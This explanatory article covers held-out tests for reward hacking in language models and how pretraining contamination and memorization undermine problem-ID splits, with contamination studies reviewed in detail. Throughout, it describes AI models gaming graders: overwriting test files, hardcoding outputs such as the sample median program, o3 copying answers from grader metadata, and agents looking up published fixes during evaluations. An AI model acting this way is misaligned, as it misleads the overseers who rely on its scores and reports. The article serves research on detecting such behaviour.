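# Held-out tests for reward hacking when the model has already seen the problems

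## What is a held-out test for reward hacking, and what can contaminate it?

Reward hacking is when an AI system earns its reward, or passes its grader, without doing the task its designer intended. To measure how often a model does this, researchers usually train it on one set of problems and then test it on others that they kept out of the training run. The test problems should be new to the model. But before the experiment begins, the model's developer has already trained it on a large part of the public web, where some of the coding problems that researchers like to use have been available, with solutions, for over a decade.

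### A problem and two ways to cheat on it

One of the older problems on LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, is "median of two sorted arrays". The programmer is given two lists of numbers, each in ascending order, and must find the median of all the numbers together, which is the middle value, or the mean of the two middle values if the count is even. For [1, 3] and [2] the answer is 2, and for [1, 2] and [3, 4] it is 2.5. The problem is hard because the running time may grow only in proportion to log(m + n), where m and n are the lengths of the lists, which rules out the obvious method of merging the lists and reading off the middle.

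A grader for this problem runs the submitted program on a number of test cases, each an input paired with its correct output, and checks whether the program's outputs match. If the grader uses only the two inputs above, a program can pass without computing a median by returning 2 whenever the second list has a single number and 2.5 otherwise. If the model can also edit the files or functions that do the checking, it can replace the tests with ones that always pass.

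*vgrout leetcode teacher demos*, a public dataset of sample answers to LeetCode problems, includes a hacked answer to this problem. According to a comment in the code, it is a simplified version, and a full implementation would use binary search. The code fails the real tests but has a reward of 3.5, the same as every correct answer in the dataset.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, give the idea an exact form. Their task is an arithmetic game: combine some given numbers, each used once, into an expression that equals a target. The model receives a solution file and a test file and can edit both. The proxy reward R_proxy is 1 if the test file reports success. The true reward R_true, which plays no part in training, is 1 if the expression really solves the original puzzle. An attempt is a hack when R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0, so

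$$\text{hacking rate} = \frac{\text{number of attempts with } R_{\text{proxy}}=1 \text{ and } R_{\text{true}}=0}{\text{number of attempts}}$$

A hacking rate depends on its denominator. If a model makes 100 attempts, solves 40, hacks 10 and fails 50, its hacking rate is 10% of all attempts but 20% of the attempts that earned the reward. Both figures are legitimate, but readers need to know which denominator was used before they can compare the rate with others.

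The formula also misses some cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to search a 50-megabyte service log for certain identifiers. Instead, it copied them from a file of grader metadata it had found. The output was correct, so a rule that flags only wrong answers would pass it, even though the model had not done the search. Thaman therefore scores correctness and exploitation separately. The exploitation score is close to the attempt rate, which is the share of attempts in which the model tries a hack, whether or not the hack works or was needed.

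### Why reinforcement learning invites hacking

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and code. The result is the base model, from which later training runs start. Next, developers often fine-tune the model on worked examples and then train it with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and coding, where a program can check the final answer, this is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

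In its plain form, that loop does not check how an answer got its score, and in coding the score usually comes from tests that cover only part of what the designer wanted. *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that had to write custom kernels, which are small programs for a graphics processor, but passed by calling ready-made library functions instead. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 solution attempts from a set that developers had used to train a coding model. In 19.4% of them, the code passed its tests but behaved differently from the real fix on a case that the bug report describes. Many of these may be honest mistakes, but a mistake that passes the tests earns the same reward as a correct fix.

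Rare hacks can spread quickly under these conditions. If a model writes 16 answers to a problem it cannot solve and one happens to overwrite the tests, that answer earns full marks while the other 15 earn nothing, so the update makes overwriting the tests more likely. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on LeetCode tasks and noted the step at which at least half of a model's answers were hacks. Models that hacked more at the start did not always reach that point sooner, because the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem also affected the timing.

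It is harder to say how much reinforcement learning itself contributes to reward hacking. Thaman compared two models that share the same pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which its developer refined mainly with worked examples, exploited loopholes in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining into reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The models differ in everything that came after pretraining, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models directly through reinforcement learning in their arithmetic game, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the others on sample solutions, about 1.2% of which contained hacks, and repeated the reinforcement learning. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then hacked in 96.3% of attempts when it always chose its most probable output.

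A model's training before the experiment affects both whether it hacks and which problems it can already solve. The second effect complicates held-out tests.

### What "held-out" can mean

Researchers use the phrase for at least three different things.

Hidden test cases are extra checks for the same problem that are kept from the model. They test whether a solution works in general or only fits the visible checks. The fake median program above would fail on almost any hidden case. When Khalifa and colleagues moved from their arithmetic game to LeetCode problems, they made at most three test cases visible per problem and hid the rest. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) hides a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten. In the optimization tasks of *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming jobs, the grader generates fresh inputs at grading time and uses different ones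 for correctness and for speed, so a program cannot store the outputs from one check and return them in the other.

Held-out problems are whole problems that the researcher keeps out of the training run. A model that overwrote the tests throughout training may have learned to do so only on those particular problems, or wherever it can. Researchers can tell which by testing the model on held-out problems it has no prior knowledge of, but not by using hidden test cases on the training problems.

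A researcher can also hold out types of exploit. For example, they could put a model that has learned to overwrite tests in an environment where the tests are locked but it can read a file of answers. This would help show whether the model learned one exploit or a general habit of looking for exploits. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites experiments in which hacks learned in one setting led to novel ones elsewhere. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a test environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, so an experimenter could hold out either problems or exploits while keeping the other fixed.

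A study can do well on one of these and badly on another. It can have excellent hidden test cases but use them on problems the model has memorized. The hidden cases won't reveal the memorization, because a correct solution recalled from memory passes them too.

### New to the training run, or new to the model

The usual way to hold out problems is to sort them by identifier. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *LeetCodeDataset*, gathered 2,869 LeetCode problems for training and testing code models, with an average of over 100 inputs per problem for checking solutions. Each problem has a unique number and a short text label from its web address. A researcher can deal these identifiers into two piles, train on one and test on the other, and confirm that no identifier is in both. That is an ID-disjoint split. (Xia and colleagues themselves divide their collection by release date instead.)

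In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector of reward hacking on attempts at 375 problems from CodeContests, a public collection of programming-competition problems. They tested it on attempts at 315 other problems, which they call "unseen". The detector had not seen these problems in training, but Qwen3-8B, the language model that wrote the attempts, may have seen some of them during pretraining.

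*LiveCodeBench* (2024), a benchmark built from recent contest problems, uses "unseen" in a stricter sense. It counts a problem as unseen if it was released after the model's training cutoff, the date after which the developer says the training data contain little or nothing. This standard covers all of the model's training, so an ID-disjoint split doesn't show whether a problem meets it.

Pretraining contamination occurs when the base model's training data includes test problems, their solutions or close variants. Popular coding problems and their solutions can enter that data in many ways. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) notes that contestants often post their solutions after a competition, and Xia and colleagues took their reference solutions from public GitHub repositories. According to *Code Roulette* (2025), the most widely circulated LeetCode tasks are in the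 training data of most modern models, which then solve nearly all of them.

Contamination is a property of the training data, whereas memorization is the model's ability to reproduce a problem or its solution from that data. *A Performance Study of LLM-Generated Code on Leetcode* (2024) reports that models tended to recite source code word for word on old LeetCode questions. This memorization implies that the code was in the training data, but contamination does not imply memorization. A solution that appeared once among billions of pages may have left nothing that the model can retrieve. It may also have left a partial memory, such as which method works, which can help the model a good deal without producing any copied text.

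"Contamination" also has other meanings in related work, which can confuse newcomers. Khalifa and colleagues use it for the share of cheating examples in their fine-tuning data. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman use "solution contamination" for something that happens after training.

### Leaks during the test

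Hamin and Edelman describe what is generally called run-time leakage, in which a model has access to the answer during the test itself, through the internet, leftover files or anything else within its reach. They found models searching the internet for walkthroughs of security challenges and, when asked to fix a bug, looking up newer versions of the code in which it was already fixed. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists similar shortcuts for coding agents, including retrieving the original pull request, the public record of the change that fixed the bug.

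Run-time leakage and pretraining contamination both give the model access to the answer, but they need different remedies. An evaluator can address run-time leakage by cutting off the network, deleting leftover files and reading the log of every command afterwards. These steps don't help with pretraining contamination, because a model that remembers a solution can write it out without opening a file or visiting a page, and the log will show only that it wrote correct code.

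Solutions to the median problem were available online long before the current generation of models existed. A Tel Aviv University course page from June 2007, *Solution of A question from the TIRGUL*, explains how to find the common median of two sorted arrays of equal length in logarithmic time. An April 2014 blog post, *Median of Two Sorted Arrays*, has complete code for the general case, and its main function has the same name that LeetCode requires today, findMedianSortedArrays. These dates do not prove that a given model trained on either page.

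The same problem is the published sample prompt for a LeetCode environment used to study reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* studies Qwen3-4B in a coding environment where the model can overwrite its tests. Someone building a new split for such an experiment can put the median problem in the test half and ensure that no reinforcement learning step uses it, but they can't remove it from Qwen3-4B if the model has already learned it. The split would meet its own standard, since no identifier appears in both halves, but the model could still have seen the test problems before the training run.

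## Does a fall in scores after the training cutoff show that models memorized older problems?

Outsiders can rarely check whether a model trained on a particular problem, because most developers do not publish their training data. But developers usually state a training cutoff, and contest websites record when each problem came out. If a model solves many problems from before its cutoff and far fewer from after it, it may have seen the older ones in training. This drop is the best-known sign of pretraining contamination, but it is not fully reliable, because scores can fall without contamination and can stay level despite it.

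### The first dated comparisons

The first tests were informal. In March 2023, Horace He posted that GPT-4 had solved ten out of ten very easy problems from before 2021 on Codeforces, a programming-contest website, and none out of ten recent ones. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023) followed this up in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* with a statistical study of 8,116 Codeforces problems. Of these, 1,378 came out after September 2021, the training cutoff for both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Roberts and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, because the cutoff, rather than a researcher, determined which problems the models could have seen in training.

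Old and new problems can differ in many ways besides exposure, so they looked for a sign that would point to exposure in particular. For each problem, they counted how often its name or number appears in public code repositories on GitHub. Copies of the older problems might have entered the training data, whereas copies of the newer ones mostly came too late. Their regression predicts the share of a problem's test cases that the model's program passes:

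$$\text{pass rate} \sim (\text{difficulty} + \text{GitHub presence}) \times \text{post-cutoff}$$

The multiplication allows difficulty and GitHub presence to have different effects before and after the cutoff. For GPT-4, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of GitHub presence went with 4.5% higher odds of passing a test case on the older problems. On the newer problems, the odds ratio was 1.000, meaning no difference in the odds, with a 95% interval from 0.986 to 1.014. That interval excludes 1.045, the ratio for the older problems, so the smaller number of new problems can't explain the change. The result for GPT-3.5-Turbo is less clear because its odds ratio fell only from 1.025 to 1.014 and the two intervals overlap.

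This is better evidence than a drop alone, because harder problems would lower the scores without breaking the link to GitHub copies. However, Roberts and colleagues accept that some factor they did not measure may affect both exposure and performance. When they asked the models to give a problem's title from its number, the models did no better on problems with many GitHub copies. On Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles, neither model solved any of the newer problems, so GitHub presence could not have predicted success on them, whatever caused the drop.

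*LiveCodeBench* reports the sharpest fall. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a base model with 33 billion parameters in September 2023. The model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and about 0% of those from September. The fine-tuned version's scores also fell sharply after August. DeepSeek's researchers had noticed higher scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged that LeetCode problems might have been in the training data. Since the base model's scores fell, any model trained from it may inherit the same knowledge of old problems.

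In *LiveCodeBench*, the scores of DeepSeek's model on AtCoder, another contest website, stayed fairly steady over the same months, so the model did not simply struggle with anything new. Several other models, including GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 family, showed no drastic change on LeetCode, so the September problems were not impossibly hard. GPT-4o's scores did fall on problems released from November 2023, its official cutoff. The benchmark has 235 LeetCode problems over 13 months, or about 18 a month, so a single problem moves a monthly score by five or six points. That noise can't produce a fall from 60% to zero, but it could produce many of the smaller changes.

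Researchers have since found a similar fall in scores in other kinds of programming. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) tested GPT-4o in four programming languages. In Java, its pass rate was 52.0% on problems from before the cutoff but only 32.8% on later ones. The equivalent rates in Scala were 35.8% and 21.6%. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell were low before the cutoff and barely changed after it. The training data may have contained little OCaml or Haskell code, leaving the model few solutions to memorize, or the scores may have started too low to fall much.

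Huang, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested for memorization more directly in *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs*. They gave AI agents 534 Linux kernel crashes to fix, and recorded whether each agent's fix stopped the crash and whether it had the same structure and logic as the human developer's fix. A memorized fix should match the developer's, while an original one often won't. With ten attempts per bug, Gemini 3 Pro stopped the crash at least once for 92.2% of the bugs fixed before its training cutoff and 88.9% of those fixed later. It matched the developer's fix at least once for 33.0% of the earlier bugs and 26.3% of the later ones. The two groups of bugs had similar patch sizes and came from mostly the same parts of the kernel.

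Memorization would produce this pattern, but the numbers are small. The paper's headline figure of 25% is a relative increase, and the absolute gap is 6.8 percentage points. The percentages correspond to 72 of 218 older bugs and 83 of 316 newer ones, which gives a standard 95% interval for the gap of about −1 to +15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap in the same direction, with matching fixes in 13.3% of attempts on older bugs and 11.3% on newer ones.

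### Rewording the problems removes the drop

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) asked in *Test of Time* whether the drop depends on how the questions are written. They had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 *LiveCodeBench* problems released between May 2023 and March 2024, changing the names, the setting and the values in the test cases but keeping the algorithm that solves each problem. In their rewrite of the median problem from the previous section, "two sorted arrays nums1 and nums2" become two sorted sequences called dataX and dataY, and the task is to find the median of the merged collection.

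They then tested GPT-4o and GPT-4, whose scores on the original problems fall after the cutoff. Scores on the rewritten problems showed no clear drop. DeepSeek's 33B model, which had the steepest fall in *LiveCodeBench*, was no longer available, so nobody knows whether rewording would have removed that fall.

The original drop disappeared when the problems were reworded but kept the same algorithm, which suggests that memorization contributed to it. If the older problems had simply been easier, they should have stayed easier after the rewrite, and the drop should have remained. The result fits better with models that recognized the old wording. It also undermines the practice of taking level scores as a sign that a test is clean.

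A larger experiment in the same paper supports this. Zhang and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints posted between May 2023 and June 2025, and used o4-mini to turn theorems from them into 1,643 multi-step questions. The eight models they tested had cutoffs within that period. Although many of the older preprints were probably in the training data, accuracy was on average 2.19 percentage points higher after the cutoff than before it, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 3.78.

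The researchers also made fill-in-the-blank (cloze) questions by removing phrases from the abstracts of such papers. Scores on these questions did fall after the training cutoff. They fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on papers from an earlier benchmark, but by only 0.7 to 2.3 points for three other models on 400 of the newly collected papers.

The rise of 2.19 points is less certain than its interval suggests, because the calculation treats 16 averages (eight models in two subjects) as independent observations even though all the models answered the same questions. If the later papers yielded easier questions, every model's score would rise. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility, noting that the growing number of preprints may include more trivial results.

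Zhang and colleagues also checked what happens when contamination is certain. They chose 40 papers from the published training data of the language model OLMo2-7B-Instruct and prepared a cloze question and a generated question for each. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much the model's answer would change if a given training document had counted slightly more in training. For each question, they ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents by influence. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 cloze questions (77.5%) but only 7 of the 40 generated ones (17.5%). It was in the top three for all of the cloze questions and a quarter of the generated ones.

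The model had trained on all 40 papers, so the difference must come from the form of the question. Part of it may come from overlap in wording, since a cloze question repeats most of the abstract. The ranking shows that a question can come from a training document without leading the model strongly back to it, but not how much the papers helped the model answer correctly.

### Why level scores do not prove a clean test

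A little algebra shows the problem. Let s be the score a researcher observes, h the score the model would have reached without any memory of the test problems, and M the boost that memorization gives on the older problems. Then

$$s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}} = M + (h_{\text{before}} - h_{\text{after}})$$

The researcher sees only the difference in scores, not how much of it comes from memorization and how much from difficulty. Suppose a model would solve 40% of the older problems without memorization and 50% of the newer ones, which happen to be easier. If memorization adds 10 points on the older problems, the model scores 50% on both sets, and comparing the scores does not reveal the memorization. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) proves more generally that, without some outside reference, scores and dates cannot identify how much of a result comes from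 leaked answers, however many questions the researcher adds.

Scores can also stay level because, as *LeakScale* (2026) notes, a model may gain nothing from an example it saw in training. The gain depends heavily on how many copies the model saw. Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the Hubble experiment, in which researchers inserted benchmark documents into a model's pretraining data a known number of times and compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without them. One copy raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point, 16 copies by about 21, and 256 copies by about 40. A benchmark that appeared once in the training data might therefore still give a nearly correct score, while a famous LeetCode problem with hundreds of copies online would give an inflated one.

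The way a researcher plots scores can also hide a drop. For *InteractBench*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 322 contest problems in which the program must query a judge for hidden information. They looked for contamination by plotting six models' scores against time, and found smooth curves with no sudden drop. But each point is the average over all problems from a given year onward, which would smooth out a sudden drop if there were one.

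For example, suppose there are eight years with the same number of problems in each, and a model solves 60% of the problems in each of the first seven years and 30% in the last. A graph of this kind, which plots the average score on all problems from each year onward, starts at 56%, reaches 52.5% by the fifth year, 50% by the sixth and 45% by the seventh, and ends at 30%. It shows the sudden fall as a slope that begins years too early. The curves in Li and colleagues are evidence against a very large effect in the middle of the period, but much weaker evidence about the most recent problems, which are the ones that matter for models with recent cutoffs.

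### Why a drop does not prove contamination

By the same equation, the score falls if the newer problems are harder, even when M is zero. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can rediscover published scientific findings, sorted its tasks by difficulty before comparing older and newer ones, and found no consistent advantage for the older tasks. An agent using o4-mini scored 64.6 on easy tasks from before the cutoff and 42.1 on easy tasks from after it, but it scored higher after the cutoff on medium and hard tasks. The comparison has only 40 tasks, divided among six combinations of difficulty and date, so it could miss a moderate effect. It does show how much an overall average can depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks before and after the cutoff.

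Scores may also fall because the training data cover some periods better than others, even if the model hasn't memorized any test problems. *AntiLeakBench* (2024), which builds questions from facts that have recently changed, found that some models' scores began to fall before the cutoff. A likely reason is that the web contains less about an event soon after it happens, so training data include less about events just before the cutoff.

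Zhang and Stadie found that scores can fall over time even on questions that the models could not have memorized. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions about events that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, and divided the questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half because they knew more about the world as it was near their cutoffs. A researcher who saw the same gap around a training cutoff would probably blame leaked answers.

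Outdated knowledge probably lowers scores less on programming contests than on current affairs, because the algorithm for finding a median doesn't go out of date. It can matter more in repairing real software, since projects and the libraries they depend on keep changing. An agent could do worse on a new bug because it knows an older version of the code.

One remedy is to bring in other models as a control. Zhang and Stadie applied it to 1,055 problems from *LiveCodeBench*, comparing GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with models that have 2025 cutoffs. At a given date, they calculated

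$$\text{jump} = (\text{target} - \text{control})_{\text{before}} - (\text{target} - \text{control})_{\text{after}}$$

If the problems became harder at the target model's training cutoff, the scores of the target and the control models should both fall, and the difference between them should stay about the same. The control models may have seen problems from before and after that date, but this does not matter much as long as their exposure doesn't change then.

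GPT-4o's jump was 9.0 percentage points at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 9.5 points at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at any of the five other dates tested. Changing difficulty would not produce a jump only at each model's own cutoff, so contamination is the best explanation. The jump is not an exact measure of memorization, because training on the older problems can also change how a model does on the newer ones. When Zhang and Stadie used control models on forecasting questions, five newer models that had a raw gap showed no significant jump at the dates tested. A drop in scores can therefore be evidence of contamination, but only after a comparison rules out other explanations.

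### Disguising the code

A researcher can also keep the problem and change what the model might recognize, instead of comparing old problems with new ones. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from popular open-source projects. OpenAI stopped using this benchmark after its own audit. In each task, an agent receives a bug report and the project's code, and must change the code to pass a set of tests.

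The researchers first checked how much the models had memorized. Human experts split each bug report into pieces, from general to specific, and gave them to the model one at a time. The model also received the task's identifier, but not the code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts looked for correct details in the model's answer that had not yet appeared in the prompt. For every model, they found clear evidence of leakage in more than 65% of the tasks. In more than 18%, the model reproduced parts of the actual fix or the tests.

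The second figure is the stronger evidence. The experts also counted naming an affected file or function as recall, but a model that knows Django, a popular framework for building websites, might guess the right file from a description of the bug. The specific lines of a fix are much harder to guess.

Chen and colleagues then disguised the tasks in four ways. They reworded the bug report, replaced the project's own names for files, functions and classes, changed the order of definitions within files, and rewrote the code near the bug so that it looked different but behaved the same. The new names are plausible. For example, a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. A translator converts names in both directions between the agent and the real project, so the agent's commands still run normally. For the versions with reordered or rewritten code, the researchers ran the tests to confirm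 that the bug was still there and that everything that had worked still did. For each of the four changes, human reviewers also compared 100 randomly chosen tasks with the originals.

With all four changes, every model solved fewer tasks. GPT-5.1's solve rate fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's fell the most, from 56.7% to 42.3%, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage.

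Most of the effect came from the new names, which on their own lowered the first three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points. Rewording the bug report made no difference to the two GPT models and lowered the score of DeepSeek's model by 2 points. In *Test of Time*, by contrast, rewording the problem was enough to remove the drop. Anyone disguising a task has to find out which parts are familiar, because a contest problem consists almost entirely of its wording, while a bug report comes with a project full of recognizable names.

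The agents also took more actions when the code was disguised. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised version to reach the same fix. The two models examined in detail used over 80% of their extra actions to find and understand the relevant code, and few to edit or test it.

### Old and new tasks, with and without the disguise

The disguise might lower scores simply because unfamiliar names make any project harder to work with, whether or not the model has seen it. To check, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, drawn from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps adding new bug reports. The disguise should lower scores on these tasks too if it makes the work harder in general, but it should make little difference if it mainly removes an advantage from memory.

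| Tasks for GPT-5.4-mini | Original code | Disguised code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 older tasks | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 points |
| 110 newer tasks | 17.27% | 17.27% | 0 |

The large gap between the rows, 46.8% against 17.27%, is the ordinary post-cutoff drop, and it is hard to interpret. The tasks come from two benchmarks with different methods of selection, and the newer ones may simply be harder. The more useful figure is the difference in differences, which compares the effect of the disguise in the two rows:

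$$(35.6 - 46.8) - (17.27 - 17.27) = -11.2 \text{ percentage points}$$

Each set of tasks serves as its own comparison, so a difference in difficulty between the two benchmarks does not by itself produce this result. Taken at face value, the disguise lowers the model's score by 11.2 points on tasks it may have seen and does not lower it on tasks it can't have seen.

The second row is the weak point, because the model solved only 19 of the 110 newer tasks (17.27%). On the older tasks, the disguise removed about 24% of the model's successes (11.2 of 46.8 percentage points). The same proportional loss on the newer tasks would have been four or five tasks, or about 4 points. Comparing that expected loss with the observed loss of zero is fairer than comparing 11.2 points with zero, and the difference is much less striking.

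Chance could account for some of that. If all four percentages came from independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference in differences would run from about −23 to +0.5 points, which just includes zero. The samples aren't independent, though, because the original and disguised versions use the same tasks, and a paired comparison would normally give a narrower interval. That comparison requires the number of tasks the model solved in only one version, which can't be worked out from the totals. The model could have solved the same 19 tasks both times, or failed several of them in the disguised version and solved as many others.

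The agents' effort is a useful measure here because a low success rate limits how far pass rates can fall but doesn't limit effort in the same way. On the older tasks, the disguise increased GPT-5.4-mini's average number of actions by 76%, from 11.25 to 19.83. On the newer tasks, the increase was 8%, from 15.82 to 17.11. The amount of text the model had to read rose by 255% on the older tasks and 22% on the newer ones. The disguise seems to make unfamiliar tasks slightly more laborious, but most of the extra work appears on the older ones. This makes the difference between the rows more believable than the pass rates alone would.

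Even so, the comparison covers only one model, and it can't show whether GPT-5.4-mini remembers particular bugs and their fixes or just knows Django well, as an experienced programmer would. Changing the names takes away both advantages. The distinction matters for a held-out test because only memory of particular bugs means that the model has already seen the test problems. A better comparison would use old and new bugs from the same projects. If changing the names hurt performance equally on both, the likely cause would be general knowledge of the project. If it hurt performance only on the old bugs, the model had probably memorized them.

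## Why does splitting by problem ID fail when the base model has seen both halves?

An ID-disjoint split keeps a model from practising the test problems during the new training run, but it can't remove what the model already learned about them in pretraining, as the median problem example showed.

One might expect contamination to cancel out when researchers compare a model before and after the run, since both versions had the same pretraining. As in the previous section, let h be the score the model would get without any memory of the test problems and M the boost from memory. Then

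$$s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{base}} = (h_{\text{trained}} - h_{\text{base}}) + (M_{\text{trained}} - M_{\text{base}})$$

Contamination cancels out only if M stays the same, and reinforcement learning can change M. If recalling stored solutions earns reward on the training half, training may make the model more likely to answer from memory on the test half too. Training may also teach the model an answer format that makes stored solutions easier to recall. In both cases M grows, and the researcher counts better recall as new skill.

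The experiments behind this argument measured accuracy. They don't by themselves show that hacking rates would change in the same way, because a model that remembers a solution may be able to pass without cheating.

### Solving problems by copying

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* provides an early demonstration. Without using a model, the researchers took one solution from each of their roughly 13,000 training problems and ran these programs on the validation problems. The copied programs solved 4.1% of the validation set when the researchers split the problems at random, and none of it when every validation problem was newer than all the training data.

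A random split of this kind puts each problem ID in only one half, and the researchers had already merged problems that differed only in whitespace. The 4.1% therefore probably came from separate entries that pose the same or nearly the same task in different words. Wrong programs could also pass because of weak test cases, but then some should have passed on the newer problems too.

The researchers also checked the pretraining path by having a 1-billion-parameter model, trained only on public GitHub code, write about 13,000 programs per problem. It solved 0.8% of the validation problems from the random split and none of the newer ones. The published validation set has 117 problems, and 0.8% would be one problem in a set that size. This is weak evidence about pretraining, and the model was small by current standards.

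### Contamination that reappears after clean training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) tested the pretraining path by contaminating models on purpose. They started from four small base models, two from Qwen2.5 and two from Gemma 3, and continued the pretraining of each in two separate runs of 25 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In one run, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The other run included none of these questions.

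Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions on the separate training questions that come with each benchmark. They trained some models on worked solutions and others with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer's score with the average score of the model's answers to the same question. They chose these benchmarks partly because they trusted that the training questions did not include the test questions, so this last stage used an ID-disjoint split.

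The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test questions appeared in pretraining, then fell back. By the end of pretraining, the gap between the contaminated and clean versions was close to zero. After both versions were trained on the clean questions, the gap widened again to more than 2 percentage points in all but one of the reported comparisons, and reached 4 points for the smallest model. In the equation, M was near zero for the base model and positive for the trained one. A researcher who scored only the base model would have missed the contamination.

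These gaps are modest, and the error bars leave out variation between training runs. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, the contaminated models were also somewhat better on two benchmarks that the researchers had not planted, GSMPlus and HumanEval, which suggests that part of the advantage was general skill. GSMPlus is weaker evidence because its questions are edited versions of those in GSM8K, so remembering the originals helps. HumanEval is a separate set of Python problems. Worked solutions, by contrast, raised scores only on the planted benchmarks.

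Reinforcement learning can also make contamination harder to detect. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that detection methods worked less well on contaminated models after GRPO, even though the training had not made the models forget the leaked data.

### Completing a question from its opening words

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found evidence of contamination in models that are widely used for reinforcement learning experiments. They studied Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with two probes that cut a question off partway and let the model continue:

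- The *partial-prompt completion rate* measures how well the model reproduces the missing text. In its strictest form, it is the share of questions for which the model's text matches the original exactly.
- The *partial-prompt answer accuracy* is the share of questions for which the model's continuation contains the correct final answer, although the model has seen only part of the question.

One question in MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition-style problems, asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B only the opening, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model wrote the rest of the question word for word, including 2^24, and then worked out the correct answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, continued with a different question about divisors.

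The table gives the results for models prompted with the first 60% of each question. Each of the two AIME sets contains the 30 questions from one year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition. LiveMathBench is a newer benchmark, and the version used here is from May 2025.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: rest of question reproduced exactly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer from 60% of question | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer from full question | Llama3.1-8B: rest of question reproduced exactly |
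|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% | 0% |

Mathematical ability can't explain the first column of results, because nobody can deduce the second half of a question from the first half unless the ending is very predictable. Llama's 3.8% is a rough indication of how often that happens. The answer column is slightly less reliable because the researchers checked only the final number, which a model can get right by chance.

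The two AIME exams are useful to compare because they come from the same competition and differ mainly in date. The 2025 exam took place after Qwen2.5 was released. Given the full questions, the model solved four from 2024 and five from 2025. With 40% of the text missing, it still solved four from 2024 but none from 2025. It filled in the missing text exactly for six of the 2024 questions and none of the 2025 ones. The numbers are small, but if the model were equally familiar with both exams, a six-to-zero split would occur by chance only about once in 40 tries.

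If a researcher split the MATH-500 questions in half, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one half and tested it on the other, the model would already be able to recite much of the test half. Checking for memorization by seeing whether the model can recite the questions requires only the model and the questions.

### Random rewards and freshly made problems

Wu and colleagues designed their study to explain a strange result. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) had trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, whether or not it was right. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded answers that matched an incorrect label.

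Shao and colleagues took their training questions from DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems. They describe these questions as distinct from the test questions and contrast their method with one that trains on the test questions themselves, so by their account the split was ID-disjoint. The score on the held-out problems still rose by over 20 points in a run whose rewards contained no information about which answers were right, so the mathematics behind that gain must already have been in the model.

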